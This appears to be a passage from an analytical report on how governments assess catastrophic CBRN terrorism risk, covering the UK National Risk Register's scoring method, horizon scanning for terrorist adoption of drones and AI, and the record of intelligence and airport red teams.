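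It is hard to tell from public documents who is responsible for the CBRN risk assessments in 2026. If no office is clearly responsible, nobody has the job of revising the probabilities when the government buys a new defence or an adversary gains a new capability.

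## Writing worst-case scenarios for national planning

The UK government assigns each serious national risk to a department or other public body, which must assess how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. The results go into the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for central government and local emergency planners. The National Risk Register is its public version.

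The UK government has published a risk register since 2008. The *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the structure and method of the classified assessment behind it, which drew on 25,000 pieces of data. It covered 89 risks, from the collapse of a large care provider to attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From a scenario to a score

A rare attack goes through the same steps as a flood or a rail crash:

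1. A department or other public body takes ownership of the risk.
2. It consults specialists and agrees a reasonable worst-case scenario.
3. It estimates the chance of that scenario happening at least once in a fixed period, and converts the chance to a score from 1 to 5.
4. It scores the harm in seven areas, which together give an impact score from 1 to 5.
5. Experts from government, industry, charities and universities challenge the evidence, point out uncertainties and help to resolve inconsistent scores.

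Likelihood and impact have separate scales. Deaths and economic cost are two of the measures that contribute to the impact score.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

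The top likelihood band starts at 25% because nearly everything in the assessment is unlikely. The seven areas of impact are human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. An attack that killed few people could therefore score highly if it frightened the public or closed essential services.

The impact and likelihood scores describe the chosen scenario, not the danger in general. If a department writes a more severe version, the impact score rises and the likelihood score usually falls. The department must leave out "highly unlikely" variations, but the published method has no numerical cut-off for them. Officials could easily exclude a scenario only because it is unfamiliar, as they might have excluded suicide hijacking in 1999.

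The scales also lose detail at the extremes, where catastrophic attacks fall. A disaster that killed 1,500 people and one that killed 150,000 would both score 5 for deaths. Chances of 1 in 600 and 1 in a million both score 1 for likelihood.

For malicious risks, analysts weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the vulnerability of the target, so the likelihood score covers more than the national threat level. They calculate the score using the intelligence agencies' probability yardstick. The yardstick's "remote chance" spans scores 1, 2 and 3, and the published method does not explain how analysts choose among them.

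Each score comes with a confidence rating, and the charts for individual risks have lines that show the uncertainty. The lines would have to be long for biological risks, because the middle half of the estimates in the follow-up survey of forecasters and biosecurity experts would span scores 1 to 3 over two years. Those estimates were not specific to Britain or terrorism, but they show how much disagreement there can be behind a single score.

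### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The UK government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over the next two years, and of accidents and natural hazards over the next five. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the reason that malicious threats can change much more quickly. A terrorist group may split, lose its territory or find a new weapon within four years, while a river's chance of flooding will stay similar.

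This makes the scores harder to compare. A 5% chance works out to about 2.5% a year over two years, but about 1% a year over five. An attack can therefore be about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a flood with the same score, even though the government plots both on one chart.

A two-year horizon is also short for deciding what to build. A new laboratory or vaccine may take more than two years to complete, so its value depends on threats that the score does not cover. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK's health protection agency, is more useful for these decisions because it covers infectious diseases and other health emergencies over the next five years.

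### The scores for CBRN attacks

To protect sensitive information, the government groups CBRN attacks in the register as smaller-scale, medium-scale or larger-scale, and publishes only the average score for each group. The scores for individual attacks are in the classified assessment.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* scored smaller-scale attacks 2 for impact and 4 for likelihood in 2023, and medium-scale attacks 3 and 4. Larger-scale attacks scored the maximum of 5 for impact, with a lower likelihood than the other two groups, in the same band as a failure of the national electricity network. The 2025 edition kept all these scores.

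The ratings for two of the groups changed in 2026. Medium-scale attacks rose to 4 for impact and fell to 3 for likelihood. Larger-scale attacks stayed at 5 for impact but fell to the lowest likelihood band, which means a chance below 0.2% over two years. The government had previously rated larger-scale attacks as more likely than a civil nuclear accident, and now puts both in the same band. Smaller-scale attacks stayed at 2 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

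The change for medium-scale attacks may make little difference to the expected harm, because moving up one step on the scale multiplies the deaths by about five, while moving down one step in likelihood divides the chance by about five. The expected harm from larger-scale attacks has fallen, unless the scenarios also became more deadly within the open-ended top band.

The UK government has explained the new scores only in general terms, saying that further evidence on likelihood and impact strengthened a number of its assessments of terrorist and state threats. Moving one scenario from the medium-scale group to the smaller-scale group could also have changed both averages, even if officials had not reassessed any attack. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so the new scores are weak evidence that catastrophic CBRN terrorism became less likely between 2025 and 2026.

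An average can also understate the chance of an attack. Suppose a group contains two scenarios, one with a 0.5% chance (a score of 2) and one with a 10% chance (a score of 4). The average score is 3, which corresponds to a chance of 1–5%. But if the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%, which would score 4. A hospital planner who wants to know whether to expect any attack of that size should treat the group's score as a minimum.

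### Planning for common consequences

Much of the planning doesn't depend on these scores. The government cannot list every possible emergency, so the assessment contains a representative selection. Planners look for consequences that many of those emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated places and the loss of essential services. They then develop capabilities they can use whatever the cause, including stockpiles and expert response teams.

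This is particularly helpful for attacks whose likelihood nobody can estimate well. Suppose a response team would be useful in three independent emergencies, which have chances of 10%, 3% and 0.1% over the same period. The third is a rare attack. The chance of needing the team at least once is 12.8%. Even if the attack is ten times more or less likely than estimated, that chance stays between 12.7% and 13.6%. The government can therefore justify paying for the team without agreeing on how likely the attack is.

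Much biosecurity spending has a similar advantage, because it would help against a disease whether it spread naturally or someone released it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) lists around £1 billion of health protection measures to support a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres.

However, planning for consequences mostly addresses what to do once something has gone wrong. Preventing an attack takes knowledge of particular people, materials and methods, which general capabilities do not provide. General capabilities also help less if the next emergency differs from the ones planners had in mind, and an adaptive adversary has reason to look for an attack they did not plan for. British pandemic planning similarly assumed that preparations for one emergency would serve for another, and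 Covid-19 exposed the limits of that assumption.

### The wrong pandemic

Until 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness. Officials reasoned that any new airborne disease would, like influenza, spread fast and have few easy countermeasures at first. They therefore expected a plan for influenza to cover much of what other respiratory diseases would require.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published on 18 July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had relied too heavily on a single scenario. The government had long ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, so a better estimate of its likelihood would not have corrected the mistake.

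The inquiry recommended that the four governments of the UK assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including how several risks might combine to make an emergency worse. It also recommended that they consider how to prevent or limit an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences. For emergencies that affect the whole of society, it recommended that the UK government stop relying on one lead department and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparation. A biological attack would be such an emergency, since it would involve hospitals, police, borders and schools at once.

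The Royal Academy of Engineering had already made part of this criticism when it reviewed the method for the UK government before the 2023 register. It recommended several scenarios for each risk, to explore uncertainty and find needs that a single scenario would miss. After that review and a House of Lords inquiry, the government lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years. It also began to measure disruption to its own services, a lesson from Covid-19. But it kept the reasonable worst-case scenario as its standard, and added others only where the impacts or the planning would differ substantially.

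A single scenario for each risk makes ranking easier and gives people ordering protective equipment a figure to work from. Officials can rank 89 risks if each has one likelihood and one impact, but ranking becomes much harder if each has six of both. Planners can still use one scenario for the ranking and test their plans against several. The case for using several is stronger for terrorism than for floods, because attackers adapt.

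### What the 2025 and 2026 editions changed

The UK government replied to the inquiry on 16 January 2025 and published a new register the same day, in which it said that lessons from Covid-19 had led to "multiple and varied scenarios" in assessing the impact of risks. It could also now update a risk whenever the evidence changed, instead of waiting for a periodic full assessment. The first round of updates was modest. Only three of the 11 main changes listed were changes to a score.

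The government added seven risks to the 2026 edition, including interference in democracy and cyber attacks on water infrastructure, and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The register now has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials do not assume that the next pandemic will resemble influenza, so the pandemic entry covers unknown diseases, which they call "disease X".

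The UK government still defines each risk by its reasonable worst case. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the risk has the maximum impact score and a likelihood score of 4. According to the accompanying guide, the share could be higher or lower, but the register presents one main version. The government has broadened the scenario that failed in 2020 but still relies partly on single scenarios, at least in public. Planners may use many more variations in private.

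More frequent updates can correct large mistakes. A failure of the water supply had the lowest impact score in 2025 and the highest in 2026, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services. Officials have far more evidence about water supplies than about CBRN terrorism, yet they changed the water score by four steps in eighteen months. A one-step change in the score for CBRN terrorism is therefore weak evidence that the risk itself has changed.

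### AI as a chronic risk

The inquiry also wanted governments to assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones and to study how they interact. The UK calls long-term risks chronic, meaning that they gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. Acute risks are sudden events, such as terrorist attacks, that need an emergency response. Officials removed chronic risks from the main assessment in 2022 and later set up a separate process for them.

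AI is on the list of chronic risks, along with changes in the nature of terrorism and the expansion of engineering biology. Departments don't score these risks from 1 to 5, because none of them is a single event whose likelihood they could estimate. Analysts instead consider how each trend might develop and what else it would affect.

When a department updates its assessment of an acute risk, it has to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, could appear in that event or make it worse. For a CBRN attack, an AI model that gave attackers more help would count as an increase in their capability, which should raise the likelihood score. This is a sensible way to treat AI, because it could make dozens of different emergencies more likely but is not an emergency itself.

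It also makes AI's contribution nearly impossible to see from outside. The government's published example is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. For CBRN attacks, readers see only the averages for the three groups, and two of those fell in likelihood in July 2026. That fall is consistent with McCallum's warning about AI and bioweapons three months later, since the scores cover only two years and include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and other evidence may have outweighed any effect of AI. But the scores are too coarse to test the warning, because even a tenfold rise in the chance of a larger-scale attack could leave its likelihood score at 1.

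## Scanning for technologies that terrorists might adopt

The National Risk Register's likelihood scores for attacks cover only two years, and terrorists can take much longer to adopt a new technology. Governments therefore also use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that could create or change a threat. *Promoting Science and Technology for Tackling Terrorism*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes horizon scanning as the first of three objectives in the UK's science and technology strategy for counter-terrorism. Experts interviewed by the Council of Europe recommended it to shorten the delay between terrorists' use of a technology and the official response.

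### How a scan works

Scanners look for weak signals, which the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking* describes as emerging issues that could grow in significance. A signal might be a laboratory result, a fall in the price of a component or a conversation on an extremist forum. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit*, a guide for UK officials, sets out five steps:

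1. Recruit scanners from different backgrounds, starting with no more than ten people.
2. Choose sources outside the organisation's usual reading, including foreign publications and interviews with specialists.
3. Ask each scanner for about one page a week on a single development, with its date, author, source, likely timescale and importance.
4. Meet to discuss the pages, and place each development on a chart of likelihood and impact, both scored from 1 to 5.
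5. Write a short report on the four to eight changes that matter most.

Ten scanners produce 60 pages in six weeks, so the group has to discard most of what it finds. The chart is a poor guide to what to keep when the subject is catastrophic attacks, because it labels high-impact, low-likelihood events "medium to low risks" and mentions only the danger to an organisation's reputation. The Government Office for Science partly makes up for this by telling scanners to cover such events in the final report.

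Officials can consult outside specialists in a workshop or through a Delphi study. For a Delphi study, the office suggests a panel of 12 to 16 people. It warns against reporting only the issues the panel ranks highest, since lower-ranked issues may need more research. NATO's *Science & Technology Trends*, which covered 2020 to 2040, combined workshops with a standing technology watch and a review of other organisations' studies.

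The office's most important advice is to plan in advance how the organisation will use the results. Without a plan, there can be nobody responsible for a warning, as happened with suicide hijackings before 2001. Each important signal should therefore go to a named official who must reply by a set date, even if only to say that nothing needs doing yet.

### What three scans produced

NATO's Centre of Excellence Defence Against Terrorism, a research and training body in Turkey, carried out a scan with the US Army War College in 2023. At two workshops, the organisers asked specialists in AI and cybersecurity, augmented reality, biosecurity and nanotechnology weapons to forecast threats to North and South America over the next five to ten years and recommend countermeasures.

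In *Emerging Technologies and Terrorism* (2024), Sim, Hartunian and Milas reported that the specialists thought it highly likely that extremists would exploit advances in farming technology to cause catastrophic damage to food supplies within a decade. They expected terrorists to use augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a person's view of the world, to meet collaborators without crossing borders. They also thought that the spread of biotechnology since the Covid-19 pandemic had raised the risk of dangerous biological materials reaching the wrong people.

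This scan had a timeframe and suggested countermeasures, which makes it better than many. But the choice of specialists must have shaped the results, because a workshop that invites experts on nanoweapons will probably hear that nanoweapons are a grave threat. The scan also gave no number for the "high" probability. When the organisers presented the scenarios in Ankara in October 2023, a key question was whether the study was an exercise in pondering the improbable. Sim conceded in her chapter that "possibility is not feasibility".

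Harvard's "blue sky" sessions of December 2021 produced a looser list. Robson Morrow and colleagues mention cryptocurrencies, gaming platforms, the metaverse and 5G mobile networks, alongside climate change and mass migration, without giving dates or likelihoods. They also list suicide drones, although Islamic State had flown drones into targets several years earlier. The organisers wanted to raise questions rather than answer them, so it is a little unfair to judge the sessions as a forecast. Their list is more useful as a starting point for a scan.

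The US National Intelligence Council looks further ahead in *Global Trends*, an unclassified report issued roughly every four years since 1997. HSToday's *AI, Augmented Reality Could Allow Terrorists to Wage More ‘Spectacular’ Attacks* summarises what the 2021 edition forecast about terrorism up to 2040. The council expected most terrorists to keep using small arms and improvised explosives. It also thought that AI and biotechnology "may offer opportunities" for high-profile attacks, that AI-guided vehicles could let one terrorist strike dozens of targets, and that augmented reality could enable virtual training camps. Anyone can check the first forecast against attack data, but the others are almost impossible to get wrong because "may" and "could" are compatible with any outcome.

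### Drones as a test case

Drones are a good test of such forecasts because officials warned about them long before Islamic State killed anyone with one. By the summer of 2002, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had reportedly sent the White House a classified memo about terrorists' possible use of cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft. That year, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control agreement, promised to look for ways to keep the technology away from terrorists.

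In 2005, Gormley judged in *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* that a terrorist drone was a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat, at present". He added that this could change because the technology was advancing quickly and new companies were selling it. In 2008, the research institute RAND advised the US government to rely on law enforcement and non-proliferation measures instead of costly sensors and interceptors, according to SpaceNews.

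Aum Shinrikyo tested a remote-controlled helicopter in 1993 but never used one in an attack. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article published by the US Military Academy at West Point, describes terrorists' use of drones since then as long periods of stability separated by one burst of rapid change. Until 2014 most groups only experimented, although Hezbollah and Hamas went further with help from Iran. Between 2014 and 2018 Islamic State used commercial drones on a large scale to scout, film, direct attacks and drop explosives. Other groups then copied its methods, and apart from the Houthis' long-range drones, little changed until 2024.

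The academy's Combating Terrorism Center dates Islamic State's first killing with a drone to October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers died. Three months later the group released a video of nearly a dozen attacks from the air.

About 14 years therefore passed between Rumsfeld's warning and those deaths. Anyone who took the warning as a forecast for the next five years was wrong, and could have spent heavily on defences against an attack that did not come in that time. RAND's advice looks sound in hindsight. Near the end of the 14 years, others underestimated the threat. Sim and colleagues note that several influential studies still called drones a "niche threat" after hobbyists had posted videos of armed ones online, because few terrorist groups had used them successfully. That was a fair summary of the record, but it was soon out of date.

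The main change in between was commercial. *On the Horizon* attributes Islamic State's success partly to its organisation and territory, and partly to affordable drones that it could buy and modify without a state sponsor. Someone scanning for threats in 2012 would probably have learned more from the price of hobby drones than from defence journals.

Many analysts also imagined the wrong kind of drone. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* quotes the terrorism scholar Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admitted dismissing early concerns. He and others had pictured terrorists flying something like the American Predator, which US aircraft could easily shoot down. Islamic State adapted much smaller drones instead.

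Drones are a favorable test of horizon scanning in one respect, because terrorists did eventually adopt them. Since at least 2015, analysts have discussed the possibility that terrorists would use self-driving cars to deliver explosives, which has not happened. A full test would also have to count warnings like this one.

*On the Horizon* predicts another burst, as terrorists learn from the numbers, speed and range of the drones in the war in Ukraine. Dass reports in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* that lone actors and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones. More attempts would confirm the prediction only if terrorists did things with drones that Islamic State could not do in 2017.

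### How quickly terrorists adopt technology

Analysts' predictions about which technologies terrorists will adopt next depend on how inventive they think terrorists are. On one view, terrorists adopt new tools quickly and skilfully while bureaucratic governments struggle to keep up. This has sometimes been true, as when extremists recruited through social media for years before the companies had moderation teams to stop them. The NATO centre leaned towards this view in its scan, arguing that cheap technology now allows even small cells to carry out mass-casualty attacks.

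Broekaert and Clarke criticise this view as technological determinism. They agree that terrorists will experiment with AI and other new tools, but they dispute that a new tool necessarily transforms what terrorists can do. In their account, adoption starts with flawed experiments. Commercial products then improve and users refine their tactics, which leads to a breakthrough and a sharp rise in effective use. After that, governments develop countermeasures and terrorists respond to them. Groups can also become less capable. Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

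Broekaert and Clarke use a theory by the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin to explain which technologies terrorists choose. Extremists typically pick tools that are cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and on sale to the public, and that work well with other new technologies. For example, the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had used smart glasses to scout the area. This was a much simpler use of wearable technology than the virtual training camps in *Global Trends*.

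Islamic State's use of AI has followed a similar course. Its supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the statement. Since supporters tend to experiment before the leadership approves, analysts may get earlier warning from supporters' online conversations than from official propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately increases the severity of more likely uses, such as propaganda and planning.

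Broekaert and Clarke's account fits the history of drones better than the view of terrorists as swift innovators, and it agrees with the evidence that most groups prefer proven methods. It is less helpful for catastrophic attacks. They limited their forecast to the most likely uses of AI, and classed an AI-assisted CBRN attack as a "gray swan", an event that is foreseeable but unlikely. The pattern they describe also comes largely from tools that groups could test repeatedly in public, whereas a biological weapons programme might stay hidden until its first success.

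Aum Shinrikyo also spent years on weapons that failed most of Cronin's criteria, being expensive, hard to make and not on sale anywhere. A scan that looked only for cheap consumer products would have missed them. Analysts should probably keep two lists, one of products that ordinary terrorists could soon use and a shorter one of developments that would matter to a rare group like Aum.

### Judging laboratory results

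Most of the second list would come from research, long before anyone sells a product. In 2022 scientists reported that an AI model for drug discovery could also propose toxic compounds. But a list of compounds is not a weapon, and it lacks most of the features Cronin associates with the tools terrorists choose. In 2026 researchers reported AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria. This was evidence that AI can help experts design a working virus, but not that it can help a terrorist make one that harms people.

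Both results belong in a scan but should be given little weight. As the CSIS brief points out, success in a simulation or a theoretical model does not necessarily lead to a working weapon. A useful entry would record who achieved the result and with what resources, what an outsider would still lack, and what later development would justify taking it more seriously.

Analysts also need to revisit how much they discount a technology because terrorists would find it hard to build, since a discount that hasn't changed in ten years is probably wrong. Gormley was right in 2005 that terrorists would find it hard to build an effective drone, but within about ten years Islamic State could buy most of what it needed.

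### How to recognise a poor scan

The most obvious sign of a poor scan is a long list that gives every item the same weight. Suppose a scan names 40 technologies, and terrorists adopt two of them within ten years. The scanners can say they foresaw both, but an official who prepared for all 40 would have wasted effort on 38. If the scanners had given five technologies a 30% chance each and the other 35 a 1% chance each, they would have expected about two adoptions in total, and the official would have known which five to prepare for first.

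Some entries are too broad to act on. The Home Office's *Future Technology Trends in Security* (2019) includes "the accelerating pace of innovation" and more automation among its overarching trends. Both are real, but knowing about them would not change what a counter-terrorism official does. NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* groups two decades of change into six trends, including a "biotechnology revolution". This breadth may suit the report's intended readers, who are senior decision-makers, but a team working on bioterrorism would have to break the trend down into specific developments.

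Many scans also don't say when terrorists might adopt a technology. In 2018 The Cipher Brief's *Terrorists’ Use of Drones and Other Emerging Technologies* sensibly warned against exaggerating threats, then listed virtual currencies, encryption, AI and 3D printing as likely to attract terrorists, but gave no dates. About 40 experts who met in Singapore in December 2023 did better, estimating both the severity and the timescale of various risks from AI. A likelihood score means little without a period of time. Some practitioners may object that horizon scanning does not aim to predict the future, as the Government Analysis Function maintains, but a likelihood score is already a prediction.

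Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on a scan's findings. Robson Morrow and colleagues asked who takes responsibility for interconnected threats but did not answer the question. The NATO centre's scan recommended only that NATO and its members "consider supporting" international work on AI safeguards, which does not require them to take any specific action.

The last fault, failing to check a scan's results, takes years to show. The Government Office for Science's five-step process ends with a written report and includes no later check on which signals mattered. The NATO centre's forecasts about farming and augmented reality fall due by about 2033, so someone should already have the job of scoring them. That person should also count any technologies that terrorists adopted but the scan omitted, because a scan can otherwise look accurate by leaving out the hard cases.

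## Testing assumptions with red teams and exercises

People who carry out a scan are badly placed to notice what they left out, so governments sometimes ask a red team to challenge the scan from the viewpoint of an adversary or an outsider. The name comes from the Cold War, when American war planners used "red" for the Soviet side. In *Red Team*, a public discussion of his 2015 book held by the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko divides red teaming into writing alternative analyses, testing security by trying to get past it, and running simulated crises for officials to work through.

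A covert test can show that a real defence fails, whereas a paper or a simulated crisis can only show that a failure is plausible. AI developers also use the term "red teaming" for tests of their own models, which are closer to covert tests.

### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, created its Red Cell one day after the September 11 attacks according to Clement, or two days after according to Zenko. He wanted papers so different from the agency's usual analysis that they would annoy senior officials. According to WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, an interview with a former member, Tenet asked for the "loose cannons and the wild thinkers" in the building. The group worked only on terrorism for about a year and then on everything the agency covered.

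The Red Cell began with six or seven people, and by design none was an expert on terrorism. Zenko argues that specialists know their subject in detail but are the least likely to notice another way of framing it. In 1999, aviation analysts went wrong by assuming that a hijacker would want to bargain for prisoners, and an outsider could well have questioned that assumption. But someone with no scientific training cannot judge whether a group could make a biological weapon, so a red team on that subject needs specialists or access to them.

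The CIA stamped the Red Cell's papers differently so that readers would know what they were. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had been a State Department official in 2001, doubted that this helped, because a labelled contrarian is easy to dismiss. Zenko acknowledged that readers had grown used to unusual views from the Red Cell, as Betts had predicted would happen with any permanent devil's advocate. In partial response, the CIA timed the papers to the president's schedule, since officials seldom read about problems that don't yet worry them.

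It is hard to tell whether the Red Cell has improved any decision. A teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations lists the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a success. But bin Laden was in the house, so the main analysis was right and the alternatives were wrong. The alternatives may still have helped by making officials check their reasoning, but the raid's outcome does not show that they did.

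Leaders can also use a red team to get the answer they want. In 1976, hardliners in President Gerald Ford's administration disliked the CIA's estimate of the Soviet threat, and the agency let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review the same intelligence. The panel reached a much more alarming conclusion, and later evidence showed that it had exaggerated several Soviet capabilities. Before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon policy office similarly produced assessments of links between Iraq and al Qaeda that were more alarming than those of the intelligence agencies. A challenge to the official view can therefore cause a false alarm as well as prevent a missed warning, and the result depends heavily on who picks the challengers.

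### Analysing an unlikely event

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of techniques for analysts, includes one for the kind of attack that concerns this subject. High-impact, low-probability analysis is meant for cases where analysts and officials are convinced that an event is unlikely and have therefore given little thought to its consequences. In outline, the analyst:

1. defines the outcome and explains why it would matter;
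2. works out one or more plausible ways in which it could come about;
3. lists indicators that would show each of these beginning to happen;
4. identifies what might prevent the outcome or make it less harmful.

The steps resemble the routine that the 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to revive. No one has to change their estimate of the event's probability, so the technique is easier to use in an office where everyone thinks the event will not happen. In a related technique, "what if" analysis, analysts assume that the event has already occurred and reason backwards to explain it.

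The main risk of red teams and exercises is that a detailed story makes an event seem more likely than it is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts worked through several scenarios for a country's future, the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

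Suppose analysts describe five separate ways an attack could happen, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that at least one happens is then at most 1 in 200. If describing them in detail makes each one feel like a 1 in 50 chance, the estimated total rises to as high as 1 in 10, although nobody has learned anything new about the adversary. Analysts can guard against this by writing down the overall probability before they describe the scenarios, and raising it afterwards only if they can name the evidence that changed their minds.

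A more modest claim is that these techniques reduce overconfidence, and one experiment supports it. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a plan for responding to an influenza outbreak. Those who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed and listing the reasons, lost more confidence in it than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. The experiment did not show whether the less confident people judged the plan more accurately, and officials who guard against rare catastrophic attacks may already be too worried.

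### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses more thoroughly than most other techniques. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations and marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each one. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

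The method looks like a good remedy for the mistakes over Iraq, but the results of the experiments are poor:

- Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested 24 people. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis.
- David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared British intelligence analysts trained in the method with untrained colleagues, 50 people in all. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.
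- Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) also randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. Many of those told to use it skipped steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent.

These studies are small, and two of them share researchers. Their tasks had known answers and took hours at most, unlike a real investigation that lasts for months. The studies could have missed a modest benefit, but they give an agency no reason to think an assessment is more accurate because its authors filled in a grid.

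One likely cause of the weak results is that the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent" are too crude. In early 2003, United Nations inspectors in Iraq kept finding little. An analyst could have marked this as consistent with both hidden weapons and no weapons, and so concluded that it proved nothing. But suppose each search had a 60% chance of finding nothing if there were hidden weapons, and a 100% chance if there were none. One empty search would then favour "no weapons" by a factor of about 1.7, and three independent ones by a factor of about 4.6.

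Mandel and his colleagues got a much larger improvement from arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's answers so that the probabilities of the possible explanations added up to 100%, then averaged the answers of different analysts. The average error fell by 61%. The grid may still be worth using as a record of analysts' reasoning, since reviewers can see which explanations they considered. An agency that wants more accurate probabilities should focus on collecting several independent estimates.

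### The airport red team

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, promised to improve airline security. In 1990 it set up a red team of four to eight people, who tested airports in secret. Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined in 1995, later complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, that FAA managers had covered up the team's findings to protect the airlines.

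An investigation by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and often revealed serious weaknesses, but that the FAA's response had led to no sustained improvement. It did not find evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The Office of Special Counsel (2003) concluded in a letter to President George W. Bush that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and thereby endangered the public. The special counsel added that the harm to security was the same whether managers had suppressed the findings or neglected them.

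The FAA did react to some of the tests. In 1996 the red team tested checked-baggage screening at Frankfurt airport, and the screeners missed all 31 test items. A regional manager then used the results to train the airlines' screeners and met German officials, who agreed to add further layers of security. Nobody told the red team about this response, and its members came to believe, understandably but in this case wrongly, that the FAA had ignored their work.

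More often, the findings did not reach the offices that needed them. Headquarters wrote to airlines about the team's results but did not routinely send copies to the field offices that supervised security day to day. It also kept no record of whether anyone had corrected the faults.

The FAA also faced a legal obstacle, because its field offices could fine an airline only for failing standard tests whose criteria the screening companies knew in advance. The red team's tests were more realistic and went beyond those criteria, so the FAA considered them unsuitable as grounds for a fine. It had no comparable way to make airlines respond to the results.

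Dzakovic also objected that in August 1999 his manager ordered the team to contact local FAA officials before one type of test. The manager said this avoided wasted trips to airports where the equipment was out of service. The inspector general accepted the explanation, partly because the failure rate had risen slightly after the order. That comparison is weak evidence because, according to Dzakovic, most of the team had disregarded the order, and the tests had also become harder.

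Zenko's account, in which the red team did its job and was ignored, is mostly right, but the inspector general also criticised the team's own organisation. The team had no standard procedures for choosing airports or for what its reports should contain, and follow-up testing was generally not part of its job. Without repeat tests of the same kind at the same airports, it was hard to tell whether security was improving.

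### Airport tests since 2001

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks, took over screening and covert testing. It promised to give screeners immediate feedback, track each recommendation and compare airports' results over time. It kept former members of the red team out of the new testing programme. The special counsel criticised their exclusion because the inspector general had blamed the managers, not the testers, and the TSA did not explain what had happened to the managers.

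Publicly reported results were still bad years later. At another Council on Foreign Relations event, Zenko said that government testers had recently got prohibited items through checkpoints at six airports in 67 of 70 attempts, a figure news organisations had reported in June 2015. The government moved the TSA's acting head to another post and retrained screeners across the country. ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in further tests in 2017.

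Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA's red team had breached security up to 90% of the time. He gives more detail about one set of tests in *The Paul Revere Forum*.

| Tests | Share the screeners missed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, checked baggage, 1996 | 100% (31 of 31) | Office of Special Counsel |
| US airport checkpoints, 1998 | At least 85% in most cases, 97% at one airport | Dzakovic |
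| US airport checkpoints, 2015 | 96% (67 of 70) | Zenko and news organisations |
| US airport checkpoints, 2017 | About 80% | ABC News |

The table can't show whether screening improved between 1998 and 2017, because the tests differed in difficulty. A failure rate also doesn't measure a terrorist's chance of getting through, because testers know the system well and lose nothing if caught, while an attacker may be less skilled and may give up at the sight of a checkpoint. The building and computer network security testers Zenko interviewed said they always get in. If testers nearly always succeed, another success adds little information, and agencies learn more by repeating the same test after fixing the weakness it exposed.

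The TSA also struggled to keep its promise to track its findings. It had a tracking system, which the FAA had lacked, but the system had not yet led to weaknesses being formally resolved. GAO reported in 2019 that the TSA had put nine weaknesses through a formal process it created in 2015 for fixing them, and had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases, the agency had taken up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

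### Dark Winter

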